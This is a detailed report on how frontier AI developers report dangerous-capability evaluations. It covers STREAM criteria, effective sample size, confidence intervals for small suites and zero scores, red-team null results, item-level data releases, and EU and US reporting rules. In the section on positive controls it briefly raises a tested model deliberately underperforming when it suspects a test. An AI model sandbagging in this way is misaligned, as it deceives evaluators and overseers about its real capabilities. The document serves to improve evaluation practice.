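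STREAM gives credit only for information in the report itself. Anthropic's September 2026 card, which refers readers to earlier cards for details of its virology tasks, would get no credit for those details. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report on a poor test can score full marks if it describes the test completely.

### Items and runs

Only a few of STREAM's criteria, mainly 2.i and 4.ii, affect whether a reader can work out the effective sample size. Most concern things like the graders' qualifications or the prompts.

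Criterion 2.i requires "the number of unique questions or other items" the developer tested the model on. If the developer used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires the length of the original and how the developer chose the subset. These details help a reader judge how far a result generalises. A reader can estimate the score on the whole test from a random subset, but not from a subset of the hardest questions, like the 45 software problems Anthropic once used, which shows only how the model does on hard questions.

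For tests in which the model works as an agent, the criterion accepts the number of subtasks, which could mislead. A report on The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, could meet the criterion by stating that it has 32 steps, although these are far from 32 separate tasks. STREAM's sample text for the criterion handles grouping better because it gives both the number of questions, 48, and the number of laboratory steps to check, 288, an average of six per question. A model that misunderstands a procedure will probably get several of its steps wrong, so the effective sample size should be closer to 48 than to 288.

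Criterion 4.ii requires, at minimum, a measure of uncertainty such as a standard error or a confidence interval with its level. Full credit also requires "the number of evaluation runs per model", and the developer must print the uncertainty measure in the text, a table or a clearly labelled chart. Developers can choose the measure, though McCaslin and colleagues encourage them to explain an unusual choice.

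A report with full credit on both criteria therefore gives the number of tasks and, if every run covers the whole benchmark, the number of attempts at each. It doesn't have to give per-task outcomes, the grouping of related tasks or the intraclass correlation (ρ), which Kaur's reporting template includes. Under criterion 4.i, on summary statistics, McCaslin and colleagues encourage a plot of the full distribution of task performance but don't require one.

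A report gets partial credit only if it meets the whole minimum, and anything from the fuller requirement doesn't count towards that. Oddly, a developer who printed a 95% interval without explaining it would get half a point on 4.ii, while one who printed the successes and attempts for every task but no interval would get zero, although readers could use those counts to calculate any interval they wanted.

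### The sample answer

McCaslin and colleagues provide sample text for each criterion. In the sample for 4.ii, an invented model called Apex 2.7 averages 47.3% over ten independent runs of the full benchmark, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The sample doesn't specify whether the interval covers variation between runs, between questions, or both.

A reader can make a good guess from the sample text for criterion 4.i, which describes the same average. It gives a standard deviation of 8.2 percentage points and a best run of 68.8%, which is seven questions, or 21.5 points, above the average. The test therefore has about 32 questions. Assuming the 8.2 points describe the spread between runs, the standard error of the average is $8.2/\sqrt{10}$, or 2.6 points, which almost reproduces the printed interval. The table compares it with the alternatives.

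| Variation covered | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| As printed in STREAM | 42.1% to 52.5% |
| Between runs only | 42.2% to 52.4% |
| All 320 answers, treated as independent | 41.8% to 52.8% |
| Runs and questions, if ρ is 0.14 | 39.1% to 55.5% |
| Runs and questions, if ρ is 0.5 | 34.5% to 60.1% |

The printed interval probably covers only variation between runs, which makes it a fixed-suite interval. But pooling all 320 answers gives nearly the same range, so a reader can't be sure which method produced the printed interval. Neither method properly accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions.

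The 0.14 in the table comes from the same sample text. When a model takes the same questions repeatedly, its total score varies only because its answers to individual questions vary. For pass-or-fail questions, the variance between runs is therefore $s^2=(1-\rho)\,p(1-p)/T$, where s is the standard deviation of the run scores, p the average score and T the number of questions. Rearranging gives

$$\rho=1-\frac{T s^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

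With 32 questions and a standard deviation of 0.082, ρ is 0.14 and the effective sample size is about 143, compared with a nominal 320. So a developer who won't publish per-task outcomes could still let readers estimate the effective sample size by adding only the standard deviation between full runs to what STREAM already requires.

With only ten runs, the true standard deviation is so uncertain that ρ could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.6. The estimate also assumes that the runs differ only by chance. In the sample text, the best run used a slightly different prompt, which would widen the spread between runs and make the estimate of ρ too low. For both reasons, per-task outcomes are better for estimating ρ.

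The choice of interval can affect a safety conclusion. A sample answer elsewhere in STREAM treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. If the same cut-off applied to Apex 2.7, the printed interval would be well below it. With ρ at 0.5, within the range Mustahsan and colleagues measured on GAIA, the interval for similar questions would just reach 60%. A reader who saw only the printed interval would be too confident that the model lacks expert-level skill.

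For a comparison with people, the narrower interval is easier to defend. In another sample, 15 experts average 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. The experts and the model answered the same questions, so much of the effect of question difficulty cancels out. The two printed intervals overlap slightly, but the experts' lead of 14.7 points is larger than its margin of error of about 11.5. Showing that this lead holds for laboratory troubleshooting in general would still take more questions.

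STREAM's sample table for criterion 4.iii repeats the average and the interval but gives the score as the mean of five runs, not ten. If the spread between runs were the same, five runs would give a wider interval, from about 40% to 54%. The figures are invented and the mismatch is probably an oversight, but a grader following the rubric would give both versions full credit. The reporting template in STREAM's appendix has a blank for an interval "across" a number of full benchmark runs, which also suggests that the interval is mainly meant to cover variation between runs. The ambiguity would disappear if 4.ii also had developers state whether their interval allows for a different set of questions.

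### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM's criteria to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports at the time. All three predate STREAM, so the grades reflect what developers reported without the checklist.

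The three graders had all helped to write STREAM. For most tests, two of them independently compared the report with every element of each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, and voted in a few cases. Only one grader initially assessed the Gemini report, because time was short. The group sent its judgments to each company's safety team and considered their objections before finalising the grades. STREAM requires an agreement statistic when people grade a model's answers, but the paper's text doesn't give one for its own graders.

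Of the 23 criteria in the summary, 16 were met by at least one report on at least one test, eight of them fully and eight only partly. No report met the other seven. These counts use the best grade for each criterion across all tests in all three reports, and no single report met all 16.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
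| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench subset, its highest count | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology Capabilities Test and a weapons-knowledge proxy, its highest count | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria apply only to certain tests, such as those with human graders.

All three reports cover the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), but none gives readers everything they need to interpret the score. Google DeepMind's Gemini report includes labelled confidence intervals, as 4.ii requires, but no human expert score to compare the model's with. The OpenAI and Anthropic reports have the expert score but no labelled intervals to show how precise the model's score is.

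On criterion 2.i, Reed and colleagues note that developers could improve their reports by copying details from a benchmark's original paper, including the number of questions. This suggests that some reports left out even the question count. A missing count is easy to fix for a public benchmark, but for a private one the developer may be the only source. Reed and colleagues published their reasons and element-by-element grades in a separate spreadsheet.

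The seven unmet criteria include providing a sample question, fully describing how the developer got the model's best performance, and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Unlike a missing interval, these gaps can leave a reader unsure what the score measures. Anthropic's report, for example, describes a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. With one answer per question, the margin of error could be as large as 17 points. But it matters at least as much whether the questions test recall of facts or the ability to plan, and readers can't tell without a sample question.

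Question format can matter more than sampling error. OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same VCT score, 59%, using a version with one correct choice per question. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The 9-point gap is larger than the margin of error, which would be about 7.5 points even if each model had answered a different set of 322 questions. The easier version probably failed to detect a real improvement, and a correct confidence interval around 59% wouldn't have revealed it.

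An earlier review also found large differences in reporting. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine aspects of their context, such as the evaluators' background and access to the model. The average score was 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 2. Reporting varied even within Google DeepMind, where four documents scored between 0.56 and 1.44.

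Reed and colleagues recommend repeating their comparison as new models come out. The Future of Life Institute's survey the following month compared the content of eight companies' tests but did not use STREAM. More recent cards still fall far short of the checklist. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published more than a year after STREAM, gives the number of attempts per question for only one of its ten biology tests.

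### Do the results support the conclusions?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, criticized the same generation of reports more broadly. He argued that companies publish test results and conclude that their models aren't too dangerous, but mostly don't explain how the conclusion follows from the results.

His main example is biology. OpenAI reported four tests of o3. It described one as close to saturated, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. Yet OpenAI placed o3 below its High threshold without explaining what result would have put it above. Google DeepMind gave the results of six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but gave no human comparison and didn't say what results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds on individual tests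 meant or which tests the decision depended on.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* supports part of this complaint. It reviewed eight companies and found that the most common biorisk tests were publicly described benchmarks, that models had quickly saturated them, and that their implications for real-world risk were uncertain.

Stein-Perlman also argued that many scores were too low because the companies' tests hadn't brought out their models' full abilities. On part of RE-Bench, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 with Anthropic's setup. METR had previously got 0.51 from an older version, Sonnet 3.6, though Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with a better setup, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on its one AI research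 test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 after it recalculated the result to allow several attempts.

No confidence interval would have covered changes this large, and running more tasks with the same weak setup wouldn't have corrected the underestimates. The last example differs because the scoring rule changed, and a reader who knew the number of attempts could have anticipated much of the effect.

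Some of the evidence he discusses was also statistically weak. Anthropic called network challenges a key indicator of catastrophic cyber risk, and reported that Claude Opus 4 solved one of one easy challenge and one of three medium ones. One success in three is compatible with a success rate from about 1% to 91%. The older Sonnet 3.7 had solved none of the four, but if two equally capable models each tried four challenges and solved two in total, one model would have both successes about 43% of the time.

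Reed and colleagues' grades support the complaint about missing explanations, since none of the three reports met the criterion for stating what would have changed the conclusion. But they acknowledge that a company weighing many kinds of evidence together may find it hard to write down a rule in advance. They suggest publishing an indicative, non-binding set of results that would signal higher risk. Anthropic gave thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how it would combine results from several tests.

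A company that doesn't explain its conclusion may still be right, but the missing explanation limits how much better statistics could help. An error bar is most useful when the company has said what score would worry it, because readers can then check whether the result is clearly above or below that threshold. Unless the company states a threshold and explains why it is the right one, its conclusion is unsupported, however good the effective sample size. Stein-Perlman is unsure how much evaluation reports matter, because he doubts that the results much affect companies' decisions about safeguards and release.

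### Which statistical details are sensitive

Developers have some good reasons for publishing less than critics want. Some of the questions are themselves hazardous. Published questions can also end up in a later model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory instead of skill.

McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave out sensitive details and still get credit if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and the report includes a statement from that body. Developers can also redact parts of a sample question. STREAM's example blacks out the pathogen, the gene and most of the laboratory steps, but the reader can still see how demanding the question is. Reed and colleagues add that publishing one question carries much less risk of contamination than publishing a whole benchmark.

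The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information by audience. The Forum is an industry body, and the tiers reflect its member companies' preliminary views.

| Tier | Audience | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public | Analysis methods, main findings, results on public benchmarks, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as governments and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, outline of enhancements to the model |
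| 3 | Only those who need it to manage the risk | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

Most of the statistical details belong in the first tier. The Frontier Model Forum wants public reports to explain the analysis in enough detail for readers to assess the results critically, and it lists statistical power among the limitations to disclose. Readers can't judge a test's power without the number of tasks and attempts. Results on public benchmarks should appear in full, which could reasonably include the outcome for each question.

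For private benchmarks, the tiers are less clear about per-task outcomes. These outcomes could count as main findings, which are public, or as detailed analysis, which usually isn't. Which tier they belong in should depend on how the questions are labelled. If a table of successes and attempts identified questions only by number, an attacker would learn that the model gets some questions right every time and others wrong every time, but not which questions those are. The table would also contain no question text that could contaminate a later test. The number of runs, the standard deviation between them and ρ reveal even less.

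Topic labels can change that, because an attacker could learn where the model would be most useful from a row showing that it reliably answers questions about a particular pathogen. Replacing topic names with group letters avoids this. Very small suites are harder to anonymise because a description elsewhere in the card may identify each task. For example, a breakdown by screening method in SecureBio's test of evading DNA synthesis screening could reveal which method failed. The developer should keep such a specific vulnerability private at least until someone has fixed it.

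STREAM's sample text for 4.i may reveal more than a numbered table would. It says that the best run used a more "academic" framing and that the extra correct answers were concentrated in the two most concerning subject categories. The first detail could hint at how to prompt the model, so a developer worried about misuse should probably remove that explanation before removing any counts.

The Frontier Model Forum also reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a capability. The effective sample size matters most for these claims, and the per-task outcomes are least sensitive, since they are all zeros if the model failed every attempt. If the model succeeded often, the developer may have better reasons to withhold details, but readers also need them less, because a few clear successes can be enough to show the capability.

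A developer that still considers the outcomes too sensitive to publish could give them to an outside institute, which could publish the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the effective sample size. STREAM's rule on outside statements requires only that the statement be relevant to the missing information, so a developer might get credit for a sentence confirming that an institute had seen the data, without any numbers that readers could use in a calculation.

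## Statisticians' proposals for error bars and null results

STREAM lets developers choose which error bar to use. Miller, of Anthropic, had recommended a specific one nine months before STREAM appeared. Two later proposals address cases that his method handles badly: suites with few tasks, and tests in which the harm never appeared.

### Miller's error bars

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger population, so his standard error covers the choice of questions as well as the variation between runs. He wants developers to print it in brackets beneath each score, along with the number of questions. Where questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, he adds the number of groups and uses a clustered standard error. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question i in group c, and $\bar s$ is the average over all n questions, it is

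$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{SE^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}.$$

The second term compares every pair of questions within a group. It is near zero if results within a group are unrelated, and large if the model tends to get whole groups right or wrong. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic's models on three public benchmarks. In the table, the effective size is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

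| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

The correction needs a fair number of groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a similar method, a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. On 100 maths problems generated from only ten templates, its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. On 40 software tasks from two code repositories, they contained it 53% of the time. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, the intervals never contained the true score, because a single group gives no information about how groups differ. A suite of exploits for a handful of flaws would also have too few groups.

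For a paired comparison of two models, Miller shows that a developer can get the standard error of the difference from the models' own standard errors and the correlation r between their scores on each question:

$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}.$$

One extra number for each pair of models would therefore let readers check whether a lead is larger than chance.

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. In his example, two models' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, with a correlation of 0.5, and repeated attempts add no noise. He calculates that detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time would take 969 questions. He seems to have used the wrong variance for the differences, 1/9 instead of 1/12, and correcting it lowers the answer to about 730. Most suites in this field have far fewer tasks than that. With the corrected variance, a suite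 of 41 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point gap, and a suite of 12 tasks has the same chance of detecting a 23-point gap. More attempts per task would not improve these figures, because the example assumes that attempts add no noise.

Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, to remove the noise between attempts. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, again with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a temperature of zero, it always gives its likelier answer, so each success rate becomes either 0 or 1. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and the intraclass correlation (ρ) rises from one third to 1. Repeated attempts at a question now always agree, but the score is no more precise than one from a single attempt per question at the original temperature.

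Almost two years later, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 follows this advice only in part. It has bootstrap intervals for two biology tests, but it is unclear what Anthropic resampled. Miller considers a bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, and his formula would have avoided this ambiguity. The card has no clustered standard errors for the Firefox or OSS-Fuzz results and no paired differences between models.

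Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, quotes a label from other recent Anthropic results: "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". He points out that readers can't tell whether the bars show standard errors or confidence intervals. Taken literally, the label means that Anthropic redrew attempts and kept the problems fixed. This leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of problems, which Miller's method is meant to include.

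Arawjo finds that when AI companies plot error bars at all, they nearly always show one standard error each way, and often don't label it. Such a bar has about a 68% chance of covering the true value and is half as wide as a 95% interval. The only report he found that used 95% intervals as error bars was from METR, whose multi-level resampling also accounts for the choice of tasks.

### Small suites and scores of zero

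Miller's method of extending error bars 1.96 standard errors each way relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent observations roughly follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that evaluators shouldn't rely on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points.

They tested this by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate simulated 200 tests each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

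That shortfall is small, but it grows quickly as suites get smaller. With ten questions, the interval contains the true rate only 77% of the time, by an exact calculation on the same assumptions. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the 18% of tests in which the model gets every question right or every question wrong. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval has no width and misses the true rate. In the other tests, the interval contains the true rate 94% of the time on average. The usual recipe is therefore tolerable for middling scores, even on a small suite, but useless for a null result.

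Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval uses the standard error implied by each candidate success rate instead of the one estimated from the data. For zero successes in N tasks, its upper limit is $z^2/(N+z^2)$, with z = 1.96. The Bayesian interval is based on a prior in which every success rate is equally plausible. After S successes in N tasks, the rate has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. The table gives each method's interval for two of Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 3 Pro, 0 of 13 complete attacks and 11 of 12 hard challenges.

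| Method | 0 of 13 | 11 of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 standard errors each way | 0% to 0% | 76% to 107% |
| Bootstrap over challenges | 0% to 0% | 75% to 100% |
| Wilson | 0% to 23% | 65% to 98.5% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.2% to 23% | 64% to 98% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 25% | 62% to 99.8% |

The last three methods differ by three points at most. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the first two because the exact interval is usually wider than it needs to be, but a slightly wide interval does little harm when the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Using a one-sided limit makes more difference, since an evaluator who wants only an upper limit, with 95% confidence, gets 21% from the exact method instead of 25%. The Bayesian interval always excludes zero because it cuts off 2.5% at each end, so its lower limit of 0.2% isn't evidence that the model can succeed.

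All the methods in the table assume independent tasks. For grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model much like the one in HiBayES, with a separate success rate for each group. In their simulations, it was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size, while clustered standard errors gave too little coverage on small suites. This result is partly due to their using the same prior to generate and analyse the data, but coverage stayed close to the target when they generated the data from other priors.

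The same model works for repeated attempts if each task is treated as a group. Its prior then has a median ρ of about 0.6, in the middle of the range that Mustahsan and colleagues measured on GAIA, whereas the HiBayES prior corresponds to about 0.09. The choice of prior can determine the width of the interval for a null result, because a set of failures contains almost no information about ρ.

### Kaur's template

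In July 2026, Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, proposed a template for red-team tests that find no harmful outputs. Its 22 fields include the trial unit, the exact number of trials and harmful outcomes, the number of generations per prompt, ρ, the effective sample size, an exact upper bound and a second bound adjusted for clustering.

Anthropic's Claude 2 card shows why she asks for several of these. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and four prompts drew at least one harmful response. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses for each prompt.

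Readers can still put limits on the rate per response. Anthropic notes that in one of the four cases the model went wrong in about half of its responses, or two or three out of five. If each of the other three prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, the total is between 5 and 18 out of 1,640, or 0.3% to 1.1%. Across the same possible counts, ρ could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, and the effective sample size from about 350 to 1,180. Reporting the number of harmful responses to each of the four flagged prompts would have let readers calculate all three figures.

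Kaur's preliminary review covered nine disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. She found only one harm rate with exact counts, presumably the Claude 2 result, and it came without information on dependence. The review predates the 2026 cards, some of which report counts better.

### Why the effective size doesn't fit the exact interval

Kaur advises against using an effective sample size in place of the number of attempts in the formula for the exact interval. That formula is for a whole number of independent yes-or-no trials, and the effective size is usually a fraction. The effective size is also calculated to match the variance of an average, but the chance of seeing no successes depends on more than the variance.

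If a model fails all ten attempts at each of twenty tasks, and the evaluators assume a ρ of 0.5, the effective sample size is 36.4. The table shows the highest average success rate compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| 200 independent attempts | 1.5% |
| ρ = 0.5, success rates following a beta distribution | 5.0% |
| ρ = 0.5, a few tasks solved about half the time and the rest never | 7.5% |
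| Exact formula with 36.4 attempts | 7.9% |
| ρ = 1, so only the twenty tasks count | 13.9% |

The second and third rows have the same ρ and the same effective size but different limits, so the effective size alone doesn't determine the limit. The shortcut in the fourth row happens to be cautious here. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the nominal counts alongside an interval from a method that models the dependence directly, such as the beta-binomial in the second row. An evaluator who reports only the first interval would give a limit of 1.5%, which is far too reassuring if attempts at the same task tend to fail together. The third row suggests that the adjusted interval also needs a stated assumption about how success rates vary between tasks.

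### From harmful responses to capabilities

Kaur's examples concern harmful responses, which a developer hopes are very rare among a huge number of requests. If the true harm rate is 1%, a test needs 299 independent prompts to keep the chance of finding no harmful responses below 5%, and it needs 29,956 if the rate is 0.01%.

A capability test is often meant to detect a much higher rate. A model that could solve 30% of realistic exploit tasks would fail nine independent tasks in a row only 4% of the time, and 29 tasks are enough to detect a rate of 10% with similar confidence. A small suite can therefore support a null result, provided the tasks are close to independent and the developer has said what success rate would be worrying. If an attacker can easily retry, even rare successes can matter, and the developer has to set that rate much lower.

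In Kaur's comparison of harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, one harmful response in 520 prompts favours the lower rate by a factor of about seven, because the higher rate would usually produce more harmful responses. Whether a model can produce an output at all is a separate question, as Kaur notes, and one reproducible success settles it.

The most useful field for capability tests may be the positive control. Kaur wants evaluators to run their test on a model known to have the capability and report how often the test detects it. Call that rate $q_1$, and let $q_0$ be the rate at which a model with an acceptable level of risk would succeed. After n independent failures, the odds that the model is dangerous change by a factor of

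$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

Google DeepMind's model solved 0 of 13 challenges. If a dangerous model would solve each challenge 30% of the time and a safe one 5% of the time, 13 independent failures reduce the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of 53. If success depends only on which of the seven types of attack a challenge uses, there are only seven independent results, and the factor falls to about 8. If a dangerous model would solve only 10% of the challenges, the factor is about 2 even with all 13 counted as independent, which is hardly any evidence of safety.

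Evaluators can't measure $q_1$ when no model has ever solved the tasks, which is common for a new, very hard suite. Human experts can show that the tasks are solvable, but their results give only a rough idea of how often a capable model would solve them. Kaur adds that a control makes a null result seem like stronger evidence than it is if the tested model, unlike the control model, underperforms when it suspects a test.

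### Publishing every task's outcome

A simpler remedy is to publish the result for each task and let readers do the statistics. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) urged researchers to release every system's result on every test item, though they accepted that privacy or practical constraints sometimes prevent a full release. They cited an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. Their main concern was that averages hide where a system performs poorly. For example, a system that classified faces as male or female was 90% accurate overall but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin.

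The same data would solve most of the problems with error bars, because readers could calculate Miller's clustered standard error or a Bayesian interval themselves instead of accepting the developer's choice of method. If the task numbers stayed the same from one report to the next, readers could also make paired comparisons between models from different companies, which they can't do with the summary figures in Kaur's template.

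Qiu shows that outsiders can analyse such data, using SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 repositories and a public archive of which tasks each submitted system solved. Qiu used the results of ten submissions to predict how much a typical score among the other 119 would vary if evaluators took 40 tasks from only a few repositories. With two or more repositories, the predictions were within 3% of the median variation for those 119 submissions. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks chosen at random.

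The same approach could provide the missing value of ρ for a null result, but only roughly, because ρ varied widely between submissions. For tasks from the same repository, the middle 90% of values ranged from 0.007 to 0.073.

Several groups tried in 2026 to make this kind of release routine. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for a common format, and Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) built one in *Every Eval Ever*. Each record in their format covers one evaluation run, with its settings, scores and any error estimates, and an optional second file holds the result for every item. They also wrote software that converts logs from common evaluation tools, including the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. By May 2026, they had collected results for more than 22,000 models.

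Adoption is voluntary, and the records still lack much information. On average across the collection's 31 source formats, only 30% of records gave the sample size behind the uncertainty estimate. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection to compare results reported by both a developer and an outsider. The outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to reproduce a result, and the developers had filled in none.

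Outcomes alone don't reveal every error. When Batzner and colleagues reran some published tests, they found that one model's official zeros on a reasoning benchmark came from blank outputs. In their own run, the model produced answers and scored low but above zero. Finding this fault required seeing the outputs, which are the part of a dangerous-capability test that developers have most reason to withhold.

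*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats every disclosure as irreversible and withholds the specific attacks, the prompts and the code. It publishes an overall grade for each system but pools the results for each type of hazard across systems. It also reports that its AI grader's error rate is above target, so a margin of error would cover only sampling variation, not grading errors. Grading errors would also affect a table of outcomes. If a grader wrongly passes 2% of failed attempts, a model that fails all 200 attempts will appear to have succeeded about four times.

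When a test has both successes and failures, the table is still better than the template because readers can check any calculation based on it. For a null result, twenty rows of "0 of 10" give the number of tasks and attempts, but not ρ or whether the test would have caught a capable model. Kaur's fields for the positive control and the assumed ρ are then the most informative part of the report. A developer could fill in both by running a stronger model on the same twenty tasks and reporting its results next to the zeros.

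## What governments and evaluator bodies ask reports to contain

A developer that ignores STREAM or Kaur's template risks only criticism. Governments can require developers to report more, and several have now set out what safety reports should contain. None of their texts requires a developer to publish the number of tasks and attempts, the outcome of each task and what the error bars cover. Under the most demanding text, the developer sends its report to a regulator.

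### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including large-scale cyberattacks and biological weapons. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes one way to comply. A developer that signs the code writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. This report is separate from the system card that the public reads.

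The code requires the Model Report to include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". The report must also describe the tasks, the scoring, any human baseline and the steps taken to get the model's best performance. The code doesn't specifically require the number of tasks or attempts, and "all results" could mean either every headline score or the outcome of every attempt.

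Developers must add at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. These help the AI Office judge whether a task was realistic and the grading fair, but they are of little use for statistics. If a model made ten attempts at each of twenty tasks, five attempts drawn at random would come from five different tasks about 61% of the time, and the AI Office would have no two attempts at the same task to compare. Even if all five failed, the model's success rate could be as high as 52%.

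If the AI Office asks, a developer must supply a "sufficiently large number" of further samples and a detailed description of its evaluations and their results, which it must keep for at least ten years. The Office could therefore probably get what it needs to calculate an effective sample size, but only if it knew to request it.

The code also requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Its glossary gives large enough samples, statistical significance and statistical power as examples of how a developer may show internal validity, so a developer could use other methods, such as inspecting transcripts. One of its examples for external validity is a diverse test environment, which is relevant to whether a result extends beyond the tasks tested.

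One rule in the code depends directly on sampling error. A developer can skip outside evaluation and the public summary if its model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on each of a set of light benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". The code doesn't define that margin. If a developer used the ordinary 95% margin on the difference between two models, small benchmarks would be easiest to pass. With 100 questions and scores near 50%, the margin is about 14 percentage points, so a model that was really 10 points better would pass about 70% of the time. With 1,000 questions, it would pass less than 1% of the time.

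The code tells developers to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which suggests the opposite reading, that the new model would have to score lower than the old one by some margin. A developer with a small benchmark would need a larger gap, which would give developers a reason to use more tasks. This seems the better reading.

Under the code, outside evaluators should get adequate time, for example 20 business days for most methods. METR had ten for its work on Mythos 5.1. This doesn't show that Anthropic broke the code, because 20 days is not a minimum, but a longer period might have allowed METR to run tests with more tasks.

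The public gets much less detail than the AI Office. A developer publishes a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results, and the developer can remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. It normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, but it can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer sends an interim version. That version has to justify the decision to release the model but doesn't have to include the evaluation results, so the AI Office may receive the justification up to three weeks before the results.

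Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's obligations also apply to developers who don't sign. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft among the signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, a year after the rules took effect.

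### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The act doesn't require the summary to include any particular statistics, so a developer could report that a model scored below a threshold without saying how many tasks the score was based on. Developers can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

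New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the testing. Those records would have had to cover tasks and attempts, but developers would have held them privately. Later amendments agreed with the governor brought the act close to California's law, and neither law requires task counts, attempts, per-task outcomes or error bars.

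SB 53 could still give some force to statistical guidance from elsewhere. A developer's framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. If a developer committed in its framework to reporting the number of attempts at each task, it would have to report that number.

### NIST's draft practices and statistical models

NIST, the US standards institute, published two voluntary guidance documents on benchmarks in early 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the first, a draft called AI 800-2, and describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

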